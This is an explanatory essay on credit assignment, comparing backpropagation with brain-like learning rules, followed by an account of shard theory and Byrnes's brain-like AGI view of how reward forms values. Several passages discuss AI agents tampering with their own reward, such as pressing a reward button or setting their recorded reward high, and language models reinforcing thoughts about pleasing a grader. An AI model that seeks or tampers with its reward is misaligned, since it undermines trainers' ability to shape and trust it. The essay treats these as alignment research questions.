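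Other methods use a judge to assign credit. A process reward model scores each step of an answer, and CAPO uses the language model to evaluate its own steps. For agents, SWEET-RL trains a critic that has access to the correct answer, which is hidden from the agent. HICRA concentrates credit on planning tokens.

Finer credit can change what the model learns as well as how fast. A method that measures each step's contribution accurately only removes noise, but a judge's scores can introduce a bias. The PURE paper argues that when a step's credit is the sum of later scores, a model can gain by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. PURE uses the lowest later score instead, so that high scores on other steps can't make up for a low one.

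The record of what happened may not show whether a different action would have done better. Zhang proves this with an example in which an agent's action always matches a hidden coin and always receives a reward of 1. The other action might have done better or worse, but the record can't show which. To find out, an experimenter has to restore the earlier situation and try the other action. Several methods instead use a language model to predict what would have happened, but Zhang warns that this measures the model's expectations rather than the other action's real outcome.

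Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found that the way an outcome is defined affects how credit is assigned. Their method credits an action by how much more likely it made the outcome than the alternatives would have. If the outcome is the exact state the agent reached, each update pushes the agent back towards that state. If the outcome is the size of the reward, each update pushes it towards any state that gives the same reward. Both versions average out to the true gradient, provided the learner knows the exact probabilities, but crediting exact states is much noisier. A single update can therefore push the agent towards a particular state, even though the average update pushes it only towards reward.

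Some methods can give much noisier estimates than others. In a test with two actions, Ramesh and colleagues measured a variance of 5.99 for REINFORCE and 0.11 for a hindsight method, which works out how likely each action was, given the reward that followed. The average estimates were nearly the same. However, the hindsight method had a perfect model. Ordinary actor-critic methods are still better when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

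### From the action to the weights

So far, credit has gone to actions, but backpropagation also has to divide it among the parts of the network that produced them. Suppose we replace the dog with a small network. One hidden unit is active when the mat is in view and another when the paper bag is. Both objects are in view, so both units have an activation of 1. The mat unit's output weight is 2 and the bag unit's is 0, so the bag has no influence on the choice. The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, which a sigmoid function converts to a 0.881 probability of sitting. The network sits and gets a reward of 1.

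For a sigmoid, the gradient of the log probability with respect to the sum is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119. By the chain rule, the gradient on an output weight is 0.119 times the unit's activity, and the gradient reaching a unit is 0.119 times its output weight. A simple three-factor rule instead changes each of a unit's input weights by the input's activity × the unit's activity × reward. For simplicity, each unit has one input, also active at 1.

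| | Mat unit | Bag unit |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation: gradient on the output weight | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Backpropagation: gradient reaching the unit, and so its input weight | 0.238 | 0 |
| Three-factor rule: change to the input weight | 1 | 1 |

Backpropagation doesn't change the bag unit's input, because making that unit more or less active wouldn't have affected the choice. The three-factor rule strengthens both inputs, because both units were active when the reward came.

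But backpropagation also credits the bag. Its output weight rises by as much as the mat's, since a larger weight there would have made sitting more likely. With a learning rate of 1, the output weights become 2.119 for the mat and 0.119 for the bag. If the bag now appears without the mat, the network sits with probability 0.53 instead of 0.5. A gradient can now reach the bag unit's input too, and it will be about 0.011 on the next rewarded trial if both units are again active at 1.

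So exact credit assignment doesn't stop a reward-correlated feature from gaining influence. Backpropagation credits whatever would have made the rewarded action more likely, including things that played no part in it. A baseline would shrink all of these changes but keep their proportions. To undo the influence the bag gained, training would have to include trials in which the bag is present and sitting isn't rewarded.

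### Can a broadcast reward follow the gradient?

The three-factor rule goes wrong here because it registers activity, not because it relies on a single broadcast signal. If a learner registers random changes in activity instead, one shared reward is enough to find the gradient.

Node perturbation does this by adding a little random noise to each unit and checking whether the reward rises. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) gives the rule for an error to reduce. For a reward to increase, it becomes:

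change in input weight = learning rate × (reward with noise − reward without) × the unit's noise × input activity ÷ variance of the noise

Suppose the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 for each unit, the learning rate is 1, and the reward is 1 for sitting and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of sitting. The four noise combinations are equally likely.

| Noise (mat, bag) | Change in expected reward | Change to mat unit's input | Change to bag unit's input |
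|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | +0.0195 | +0.195 | +0.195 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | +0.0195 | +0.195 | −0.195 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | −0.0226 | +0.226 | −0.226 |
| −0.1, −0.1 | −0.0226 | +0.226 | +0.226 |
| Average | | +0.21 | 0 |

Backpropagation gives the same averages as node perturbation. The mat unit's gradient is 0.238 when the network sits and 0 when it doesn't, and the network sits 88.1 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.21. Unlike backpropagation, node perturbation changes the bag unit's input on every trial, and those changes only average out to 0.

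Units can also supply their own randomness. In *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues treat each unit as a small agent that draws its output at random and applies REINFORCE to its own weights, using a reward shared by all the units. They prove that these local updates together give an unbiased estimate of the whole network's gradient. They cite Fiete and Seung, who had shown that this method is a special case of node perturbation when the noise follows a bell curve.

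Broadcasting a prediction error instead of the raw reward helps the three-factor rule in a similar way, because positive and negative errors roughly cancel once the reward is familiar. Activity that occurs regardless of the outcome then gets no credit on average, but any activity that accompanies better outcomes still does, whether or not it caused them.

### The price in noise

The noise is manageable with two units, but with a million, each unit's update depends on a reward that 999,999 others have also disturbed. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) analyses a setting in which the added variance grows in proportion to the number of units for node perturbation, and with the square of that number for weight perturbation, which adds noise to each weight instead. Making the noise smaller doesn't help much. *Node Perturbation Can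 Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found that the updates lined up with backpropagation's equally well whether the variance of the noise was one millionth or one ten-thousandth.

Noise can also affect where learning ends up. Gupta and colleagues trained small networks of random units to recognise handwritten digits and predict house prices. Backpropagation did clearly better at both tasks. The random units levelled off at worse solutions, and several kinds of baseline failed to close the gap. Each unit was learning while the others behaved randomly, which makes it hard to find out what would work best once the others behave less randomly. An unbiased rule can therefore produce a different network from backpropagation in practice. In the same study, random units could do better than backpropagation on a task with highly correlated data.

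But counting units may exaggerate the problem. According to *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026), the length of a trial and the effective number of dimensions in a task also matter, and weight perturbation can sometimes match or beat node perturbation. Evolution strategies provide further evidence. They add noise to all the weights of many copies of a model, score each copy, and move the original towards the copies that scored best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, and reports strong results across several benchmarks.

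Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a model can keep improving even when every noisy copy of it does worse than the original. Random changes to a trained model mostly do harm, but some do less harm than others, and averaging many such comparisons gives a useful direction for changing the model. This works for models already trained with backpropagation. Training from scratch is harder, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it takes large populations of noisy copies. If brains rely on a broadcast signal, they may likewise learn best when adding a new habit to concepts they already have.

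### How close does cortex come to backpropagation?

Many neuroscientists doubt that a broadcast signal is enough for everything the cortex learns. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, argue that learning on the brain's scale needs errors specific to each neuron, and that backpropagation is the best known way to produce them. They also list reasons why the brain can't run it exactly as engineers do. To compute the mat unit's gradient, the network multiplied an error of 0.119 by an output weight of 2, the same weight that carried the unit's signal forward. Synapses carry signals only one way, so a brain would need a second set with matching strengths to send the error back. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Errors can also be negative, but firing rates can't. And standard backpropagation alternates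 between acting and learning, while a brain does both at once.

**Feedback alignment** avoids weight transport by sending errors back through fixed random weights. It can work because the forward weights gradually come to resemble the backward ones. It also credits units that had no effect on the choice, such as the bag unit. If the backward weights to the mat and bag units happened to be 1 and 0.5, the signals reaching them would be 0.119 and 0.06. Max and colleagues note that the sign of an error matters more for learning than its size. Even so, according to *Local processors*, feedback alignment and similar local methods have not yet matched backpropagation on large image and language tasks.

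**Predictive coding** is the theory that each area of the cortex predicts activity in another, and that some neurons signal the mismatch. Under certain assumptions, its weight changes are the same as backpropagation's. Max and colleagues built a predictive coding model with separate groups of neurons for predictions and errors, and based its connections on the monkey visual cortex. In tests with up to five areas, it did as well as an ordinary network trained with backpropagation. Two rival models, which compute errors inside the branches of prediction neurons, did badly with more than two areas.

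In some of these simulations, the model learned well even though its weight changes were as much as 90 degrees away from backpropagation's, so the two sets of changes had almost nothing in common. Two learners can therefore do a task equally well after changing quite different connections. They might then behave differently in a situation that training didn't cover, though Max and colleagues didn't test this. They also used tasks that came with correct answers, so they haven't yet shown that the model can learn from reward alone.

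**Prospective configuration** departs further from backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain first settles into the activity that would have produced the right result, and only then changes its synapses to make that activity more likely next time. In its example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the path from the sight of the river to the expected sound, and because the two expectations share part of that path, the bear's expectation of smelling salmon weakens too. In prospective configuration, the shared neurons become less active before any synapse changes. This creates an error in the salmon prediction, and the network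 strengthens the salmon connection to compensate.

In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, and it forgot less when tasks alternated. It also reproduced the result of an experiment in which people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. When people later felt the "blue" force against a red background, they also adjusted how they moved on blue trials. In prospective configuration, the force partly activates the network's unit for the blue context, so the network can assign credit to that unit and change its connections even though the background is red. In the backpropagation network that unit stayed inactive, so its connections didn't change.

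The two methods differ in which features get credit, but the comparison is with a network that receives feedback only as an error. A network that took the force as an input, and inferred the context from it before acting again, might do the same with backpropagation. Song and colleagues point out that the two methods form a continuum. If synapses change before the activity settles, the changes match backpropagation's.

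### Teaching signals in single neurons

Until recently there was little direct evidence that individual neurons in the cortex receive their own teaching signals. In an experiment reported by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in March 2026, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues looked for them. Such signals are usually hard to find because nobody knows which way a given neuron ought to change, so the researchers chose the direction for each neuron themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display, so that the mouse earned a sugary reward by making some of them more active and others less active.

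The mice learned this within a week, while the researchers recorded from each neuron's cell body and its dendrites, the branches that receive input. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites during learning, and when the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn. A single broadcast number can't signal that one neuron should become more active and its neighbour less active. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

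It isn't yet evidence of backpropagation. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so the experiment doesn't show that an error can travel back through several layers, which is the hard part. The display also showed the mice how they were doing, so the signals may have come from that visual feedback and not from the reward. Max and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend beyond this unusual task.

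### Where the differences lie

The clearest difference between the rules is bias. Averaged over many trials, node perturbation pushes the weights in the same direction as backpropagation. Feedback alignment and the simplest three-factor rule push them in a different direction, which more trials don't correct. Engineers' methods are biased too. Although backpropagation computes gradients exactly, they are often gradients of something slightly different from the expected reward. Discounting gives distant rewards less weight, clipping limits how quickly rare actions can become more likely, an inaccurate critic gives some situations the wrong value, and GRPO's formula can favour answers of a certain length.

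Variance in the updates could also lead two animals with the same rule and the same rewards to respond differently to things that never affected the reward. In the node perturbation example, the bag unit's input moves on each trial by about 0.21 times the learning rate, in a random direction. With a learning rate of 0.01, and if the bag's output weight stayed at 0, 100 trials would typically leave that input about 0.02 away from where it began, while the mat unit's input would have risen by about 0.2. The bag unit's drift is small by comparison, but the reward doesn't correct it.

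A learning rule is local if it changes each synapse using only information available there. Backpropagation isn't local, because it uses the strength of every connection between a weight and the output, whereas a synapse in the brain has only its own activity and whatever chemicals and feedback reach it. Locality doesn't dictate a particular outcome, since node perturbation is local and still gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Teaching signals can also fall between one number broadcast to every neuron and a separate error for each. *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) simulated a teaching chemical that spreads from neurons that receive feedback to their neighbours, and found that it improved learning on three tasks. Under such a rule, a neuron's credit would depend partly on its location.

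The last difference is which circuits reward reaches, and it may matter more for values than the other three. When engineers fine-tune a whole language model with reward, the gradient can change every layer, including those that form its concepts. In the small network, it changed both what the mat unit responds to and how much that unit counts. In the brain, dopamine goes mainly to the striatum, so reward may mostly change how much existing concepts count, unless the cortex's own teaching signals also carry information about reward. This difference comes from the wiring rather than from backpropagation itself. An engineer can use reward to train only a network's last layer, and backpropagation will then leave the concepts formed in the lower layers unchanged.

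## What does shard theory say reward reinforces?

If reward mostly changes how much existing concepts influence decisions, then what people come to want depends on which concepts were in use when the reward came. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, is an account of human values built on this idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, summarises the theory with an example. When someone sees a friend smile, a reward circuit in their brain fires. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a "friendship" shard, a set of influences on decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

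### A brain that learns from scratch

Pope and Turner assume that most knowledge in the cortex is learned from scratch. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that genes lay out the structure of the cortex at birth, but that this layout contains little information about behaviour. Genes keep the heart beating, make a hand flinch from pain and draw a baby's eyes towards faces. They can't easily supply a wish for juice, because each brain forms its own concept of juice, in a place that can't be predicted from genes.

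One objection is that many attitudes are partly heritable, and that twins raised apart often have similar preferences. Pope accepts this, and his starting guess for almost any trait is that genes and environment each account for about half. He thinks genes mostly act indirectly, for instance by making one child's reward circuits respond more strongly to sugar. If so, two children who drink the same juice get different rewards, and a difference in what they come to want may have nothing to do with how their brains assign credit.

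Pope and Turner also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and forms its concepts in the process. Finally, they assume that simple built-in circuits produce reward when, for example, sugar reaches the tongue, and that the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward. Things that predict reward become rewarding too, as the sound of a biscuit tin does for a dog.

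Pope doesn't think these assumptions explain everything. In one experiment, rats that had always found a salty spray unpleasant went straight to it after an injection made their bodies react as if they were short of salt. No reward had taught them to do this. Pope, like the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, explains this by proposing that genes can direct an animal towards whatever it has learned to associate with the taste of salt.

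### Why the child wants juice

Suppose a baby happens to grab a juice pouch and drink from it. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the impulse to grab a pouch in front of her. Another day the pouch is behind her, and she happens to turn round, see it, grab it and drink. Turning round now gets credit too, so she becomes more likely to do it when she expects a pouch to be behind her. After many rewards like these, she has a collection of habits that lead to juice and depend on her concept of it. Pope and Turner call this collection a juice shard. Once she can plan, the shard favours plans that she expects to end in juice, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding at an auction.

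Pope and Turner conclude that she wants the juice rather than the firing of her reward circuit, even though the circuit fired every time she drank. When she reached for the pouch, she was thinking about the pouch. She didn't know she had a reward circuit, so no thought about it could have contributed to her decision or been strengthened by credit assignment. By the time she learns what a reward circuit is, she already wants juice and many other things, and she will judge any plan to stimulate the circuit by whether it would help her get them. Pope makes a similar point about adults, who don't want brain surgery that would convince them everything is going well.

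This argument rules out only things the baby doesn't know about. She does notice the sweet taste and the pleasure of drinking at about the moment the reward arrives, so either could gain credit alongside the juice. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a 2026 forum discussion, lists nine theses in which Lawrence Chan has summarised shard theory. One is that shards generally concern things in the world, as the learner understands it, rather than pure sensations. The juice example doesn't establish that. Turner himself thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, so this wouldn't make them reward optimizers, but it would mean they want the pleasure more than the pizza itself.

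The theory does better at explaining why people's wants change with the situation. Someone on a diet may hide the Oreos from themselves. If they gave Oreos and fitness fixed weights, hiding the Oreos would achieve nothing, because seeing them wouldn't make them want Oreos more. According to Pope, seeing an Oreo activates one shard and thinking about the future activates others, so the person hides the Oreos while those other shards control their behaviour.

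He sees something similar in an artificial agent. Experimenters trained it in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Turner's group then found that the agent had two habits. It headed for the cheese when there was some nearby, and otherwise for the top right.

### When thoughts of reward take part

Turner's essay on reward uses the example of going for pizza with friends after work. Beforehand, you might think it will be fun to see your friends and that the pizza shop is nearby. At the till, you decide to take out your wallet. The taste of the pizza triggers a reward, and credit assignment makes many of these thoughts more likely in similar situations.

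But suppose you were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. That thought helped you get the pizza, so it gains credit, and you become a little more inclined to do things for the sake of reward. Turner adds that the effect would be mixed, because you must also have been thinking about ordinary things, such as where the shop was.

Turner concludes that the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is to already make decisions with reward in mind. An agent might also press its own reward button by accident early in training and get credit for pressing it. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing the button would do. He expects that by then an agent that cares about putting trash away would refuse to press it, because doing so would make the agent care about the button and neglect the trash.

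Leon Lang describes a possible exception in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. An agent with a strong built-in bonus for exploring might learn where its reward is recorded, become curious about setting the reward to a high value, and succeed. This scenario requires eight conditions to hold at once, including that the agent's curiosity stops it from thinking about how the experiment would change its goals. Lang still finds the scenario plausible enough to take seriously.

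### How much does the learning rule matter to the theory?

Pope and Turner don't commit to a particular credit assignment algorithm for the brain. They suspect that people start with a fairly crude one and reliably learn better ones. Someone who falls ill after a long dinner may blame the oysters instead of the last thing they ate, because they know something about food poisoning. If that knowledge changes what they want to eat in future, the rule they were born with no longer determines by itself what they come to want.

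Turner's essay makes two claims, and the learning rule matters more for the second. The first is that reward is a signal that changes the learner, not a description of what is good. He thinks this is true of any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. The second is that trained agents mostly won't want reward itself, and he expects this to depend on the algorithm and the rest of the training set-up. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly chooses whatever actions maximise its expected reward, would want reward. Turner suspects that whether an agent wants reward depends mainly on how much of its computation consists of searching through options as it acts.

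The essay originally described reward in policy gradients as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, because an update can also create an influence that wasn't there before. In the small network, for example, the paper bag's output weight rose from zero although the paper bag had played no part in the choice.

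Even so, existing concepts affect what an update does. Turner's example is someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. A small change can teach them to run away from large furry animals in general, because they already have most of what that behaviour requires. Pope describes an experiment in which a network learned to tell whether points lay inside a circle. After training, most small changes to its weights altered the circle's radius instead of making an exception for a single point.

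Pope takes this as evidence that the data a learner receives matters more than its architecture or optimizer. He thinks human value formation and deep learning work on similar principles, and that both favour solutions that still work after small random changes to their connections. He also cites work showing that image classifiers with different architectures learn images in much the same order. If he is right, credit assignment builds values in both brains and machines, but the differences between the brain's rule and backpropagation matter little.

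Pope's evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because comparing architectures doesn't test different learning rules. Pope also points out that blind and sighted people have much the same moral values despite very different sensory data, and that people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since infancy behave much like everyone else. This suggests that human values are robust. But blind and sighted people presumably share a learning rule and most of their reward circuits, so their similarity is a problem for the view that data matters most. Pope's interviewer, Daniel Filan, made the related point that if data shapes learning so strongly, people and language models should turn out quite different.

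Shard theory also contains some tension over how much the order of events matters. One of Chan's theses is that value formation depends heavily on the path learning takes but relatively little on architecture, whereas Pope argues that deep learning isn't very sensitive to order.

### Which thoughts count as responsible?

The claim that "the responsible thoughts get credit" is hard to test until someone defines responsibility. Lang defines a shard roughly as a set of computations that were useful in steering towards reward in the past. But if an agent does something useless just before it does something that earns reward, a policy gradient is likely to strengthen both. The useless action then influences behaviour without belonging to any shard. Lang also considers it nearly a tautology that an agent trained this way repeats what came before reward, because engineers designed the algorithm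 to do that. The claim is substantive for people, since nobody knows for certain that people learn this way.

Applying two of the rules from the last section to an example shows why the question matters. Suppose a unit in a network stands for the thought "this will be rewarding", and the network then earns a reward.

| The thought of reward was | Simple three-factor rule | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
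| Absent | No change | No change |
| Present, but without influence on the choice | The thought becomes easier to trigger | The thought gains influence on the choice, but becomes no easier to trigger |
| Part of what caused the choice | The thought becomes easier to trigger | The thought gains influence and becomes easier to trigger |

The baby with the juice is in the top row, so Pope and Turner's conclusion about her holds under either rule. But it depends on her not thinking about reward at all. If someone notices in passing that the pizza will be rewarding but would have eaten it anyway, both rules still strengthen that thought, though by different amounts. A baseline is unlikely to cancel much of this over time, because people tend to think about reward when one is coming.

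Several concepts may also contribute to the same choice. Pope describes *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, a paper on language models that learn to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. After pretraining, a model already has a concept of logical consequence, but further training often connects its answers to a cruder cue instead, such as how many words the sentences share. The model then gets every training example right but fails on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can predict from the training examples which concept the model will use. The training used correct answers rather than reward, but it shows that a theory of credit can yield testable predictions once someone specifies the available concepts, the data and the rule.

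Shard theory's account is harder to test when the reward is internal. Filan, who is vegan, avoids meat because of his principles, not its taste. Pope suggests that people learn a preference for symmetry in their moral beliefs, and that the brain can reward thoughts by standards it has learned during life. This may be right, but nobody can observe such a reward directly, so almost any value could be explained this way after the fact.

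### Can a value survive when it isn't needed?

Turner once proposed training an AI to value diamonds by first rewarding it for approaching them. Its trainers would then teach it to solve mazes, play chess and do many other things, always with a diamond waiting at the end. He expected its diamond shard to be active at the start of each task and so to keep gaining credit. Lang doubted this, and wrote down a simple version of the theory to show why:

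action probabilities = softmax of the sum over shards of (activation × bids)

A shard's activation is how strongly the situation triggers it. Its bids are scores for the possible actions, and the softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities. Training an agent to solve a maze might teach the diamond shard to bid for the right turns. Or it might lower that shard's activation while another shard learns the maze. If this happened often enough, the diamond shard could lose all its influence.

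A small calculation shows when each would happen. Suppose the agent must turn left or right, and right is correct. Each shard's bid is its score for right minus its score for left. The diamond shard and a maze shard both have an activation of 1, the maze shard bids 2, and the learning rate is 1. If the agent turns right and gets an advantage of 1, the diamond shard changes as follows.

| Diamond shard's bid | Probability of turning right | Change in its activation | Change in its bid |
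|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpful) | 0.953 | +0.047 | +0.047 |
| 0 (idle) | 0.881 | 0 | +0.119 |
| −1 (unhelpful) | 0.731 | −0.269 | +0.269 |

So the gradient changes what an active but unnecessary shard bids for, but not how strongly the shard activates. The idle diamond shard starts bidding for turning right, which has nothing to do with diamonds, so the circuit could survive many tasks and gradually stop being a preference for diamonds. If the shard is unhelpful, its activation falls and its bid improves, so both of Lang's possibilities happen at once. Real networks are less tidy, because activations and bids depend on weights that many situations share, and weight decay can shrink a circuit that does nothing.

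Turner replied that he didn't find Lang's mechanism especially plausible. He agreed that the diamond shard could lose influence in some ways, but thought the question was how much. He argued that people who take up a fun new activity don't usually lose their other important values. That is true, but they also usually keep seeing their friends and eating the food they like, so they still get reward for acting on their old values.

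Turner also argued that when one shard already earns the reward, competing shards have little to learn from. The calculation supports him, since every change shrinks as the right turn becomes more certain. But this protects whichever shard succeeds first, so if the maze shard learns the maze before the diamond shard does, the diamond shard will have little to learn from.

They also disagreed about why the agent would keep its concept of a diamond. Turner thought the policy gradient would preserve the concept by giving it credit for reward. Lang thought the agent would keep it because it helps predict the world, whatever the reward. Both could be right about a network that learns from both prediction and reward. In a brain where dopamine mostly reaches the striatum, Lang's explanation seems more likely.

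### Can learned predictions outrun reinforcement?

Peli Grietzer describes a case in which an action gains credit but the learner still ends up avoiding it. A man who cares a lot about mathematics studies it every evening. One evening he takes ketamine first, knowing little about it, and enjoys himself but makes no progress. The enjoyment reinforces taking ketamine before studying. But he has also learned that ketamine ruins his studying, so his strong mathematics shard now weighs against taking it, and this single experience leaves him less likely to take it again.

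A commenter drew the general lesson that a learner's predictions can change faster than the basic credit-assignment rule changes its habits. The man only needs to know what the drug does to his studying, and doesn't need to reflect on how it might alter his values, as Turner's agent does when it refuses to press the button.

How long this protects him depends on how strongly his mathematics shard opposes the drug and how much each use adds in the drug's favour. Suppose the shard contributes −4 to the decision to take the drug, on the same scale as in the maze, and each use adds 0.5. His chance of taking it on any evening starts at 1.8 per cent. Four more uses would take about 124 evenings on average and raise the chance to 12 per cent. Without the shard's opposition, they would take about six evenings. So the opposition works mostly by making him take the drug less often, which limits how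 often the drug can gain credit. If evenings of good mathematics strengthen the shard in the meantime, its opposition may last indefinitely.

Grietzer also proposed training an agent on a game that rewards it for jumping high, then adding green potions that make it jump less high but multiply its reward, so that drinking them increases its reward overall. Grietzer tentatively predicted that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, but hadn't yet run the experiment when asked later about the result. The prediction looks doubtful for an agent trained only with PPO. Its actor and critic both learn from reward, which favours the potions, and it has no separate predictive learning that could develop faster than they do. An agent that also learned to predict the effects of its actions would be a fairer test.

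### A learner that already knows about reward

In 2022 Turner considered whether an agent might think about reward early in training and have that thought reinforced. He saw no particular reason to expect such thoughts. An agent that puts trash away in a blue room, he argued, could just as well think that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up valuing blue walls.

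The comparison works best for a network that starts with random weights. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about rewards, graders and training before it receives its first reward. In a note added in 2025, Turner wrote that he hadn't realised in 2022 that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible so early. He now thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's ratings of a model's answers, may well reinforce those thoughts, but that experiments are needed to find out.

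This moves language models out of the top row of the table about thoughts of reward, where the choice of rule didn't matter. If a model trained with GRPO writes in its reasoning that the grader will like a certain answer, and that answer scores well, the sentence about the grader gains credit. The model's thoughts about the task also gain credit, much as the pizza eater's thoughts about the shop do.

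One contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects smarter ones to form an accurate concept of reward and, by default, to start pursuing reward. An accurate concept isn't enough, since most people who know about dopamine don't devote their lives to pursuing it. But people want things like juice and friends for years before they hear of dopamine, whereas a language model learns about reward before it receives any. By then the model has also read a great deal about juice and friends, so thoughts of reward would compete with thoughts of many other things.

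## What does the brain-like AGI account say reward reinforces?

Pope and Turner left open which learning rule the brain uses. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes one. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised January 2026) is about a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would use the same kinds of learning algorithms as the human brain. Much of the series explains how he thinks brains come to want things. In his account, reward attaches good or bad feelings to concepts, and people then plan around the concepts that feel good.

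### Thoughts and the predictors that judge them

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. According to *Two subsystems*, the third post in the series, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and learns its contents from scratch during life. It includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes fix most of its wiring.

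Every decision involves both parts. The cortex produces a thought, a term Byrnes uses broadly to include plans, memories and whatever someone is looking at. Trained predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, use the concepts active in that thought to predict what is coming, such as a sweet taste or a burst of stress hormone. He places most of them in the striatum and parts of the amygdala. The most important one predicts the valence, meaning how good or bad the thought is overall. Hardwired circuits in the Steering Subsystem combine these predictions with direct information about pain, hunger and taste to set the actual valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can move muscles, but if the valence is very negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

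Genes can't specify in advance where a brain will store a learned concept, which is the problem Pope raised about juice. The predictors solve it because genes can wire up a circuit that responds to the prediction "sweet taste soon", and a predictor can then learn which thoughts justify that prediction.

Byrnes gives the example of going upstairs for a sweater. Once he has the sweater on, the hardwired circuits set the valence based on the warmth. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, they have no such evidence, so they set the valence to the predictor's current prediction, which is positive and keeps him climbing. In both cases, the resulting valence is the target for correcting the prediction from a moment earlier. On the stairs this works much like TD learning, because each new prediction corrects the one before it.

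In textbook TD learning, the predictor learns to estimate the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain's predictor comes closer to guessing only the next valence that the hardwired circuits will set on their own evidence. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20.

### A slice of cake

Byrnes's main example is the first time he ate prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. He would have said beforehand that it would be delicious, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction. When he took a bite, the taste signal went to his cortex, where it added to what he knew about the cake, and to his brainstem, where it triggered hardwired reactions, including salivation and a strongly positive valence. Because these reactions were stronger than predicted, the Steering Subsystem sent correction signals to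 the Thought Assessors. From then on, the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" led them to predict the stronger reactions.

Byrnes calls this step credit assignment because the concept gets credit for the taste. Before the bite, his brainstem could respond to sugar on the tongue but not to the idea of this cake. Afterwards, the idea alone had positive valence, and he was willing to plan around it, for example by dropping hints to his family before his birthday.

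### The active thought gets the credit

Byrnes's rule, as a first approximation, is: "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." A simple version of the valence predictor shows what this means. Suppose it multiplies each concept's activity by a weight and adds up the results. After each bite, it corrects itself:

change in a concept's weight = learning rate × (actual valence − guessed valence) × the concept's activity

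Suppose someone eats the cake in a café. The concept of eating the cake has an activity of 1, the café concept 0.5, and the tax return concept 0. The actual valence is 1, the learning rate is 0.4, and all the weights start at 0.

| Bites | Cake weight | Café weight | Valence guessed at the next bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| In the long run | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

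The tax return gains nothing, and the café gains half as much as the cake even though it did not affect the taste. Thinking about the café will now feel mildly good even without cake. This is the delta rule again, with concepts in place of the light and the tone. Credit now depends on the person's attention as well as the scene, because someone who hardly noticed the café would give it hardly any credit.

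### Five qualifications

Byrnes adds that a predictor can credit only the concepts it has access to. If the predictor for nausea gets input from the taste areas of the cortex but not from the hearing areas, it can learn to link nausea to a taste but never to a sound. This may be why rats easily learn to associate nausea with tastes but hardly learn to associate it with sounds at all. Such limits speed up learning when they exclude irrelevant causes. Because they come from the brain's wiring, two learners with the same learning rule but different wiring could credit different things.

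The timing of credit also matters. Byrnes imagines being punched in the back while walking down the street thinking about last night's television. If the active thought got the credit instantly, the television programme would make him expect pain. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this by moving attention to the punch before the predictors update, though a weak false association may remain. In his 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says involuntary attention and changes in learning rate strongly influence what the predictors learn. In one example, a spider jumps out from an exercise bike, and after that single fright the bike is only weak evidence of anything bad.

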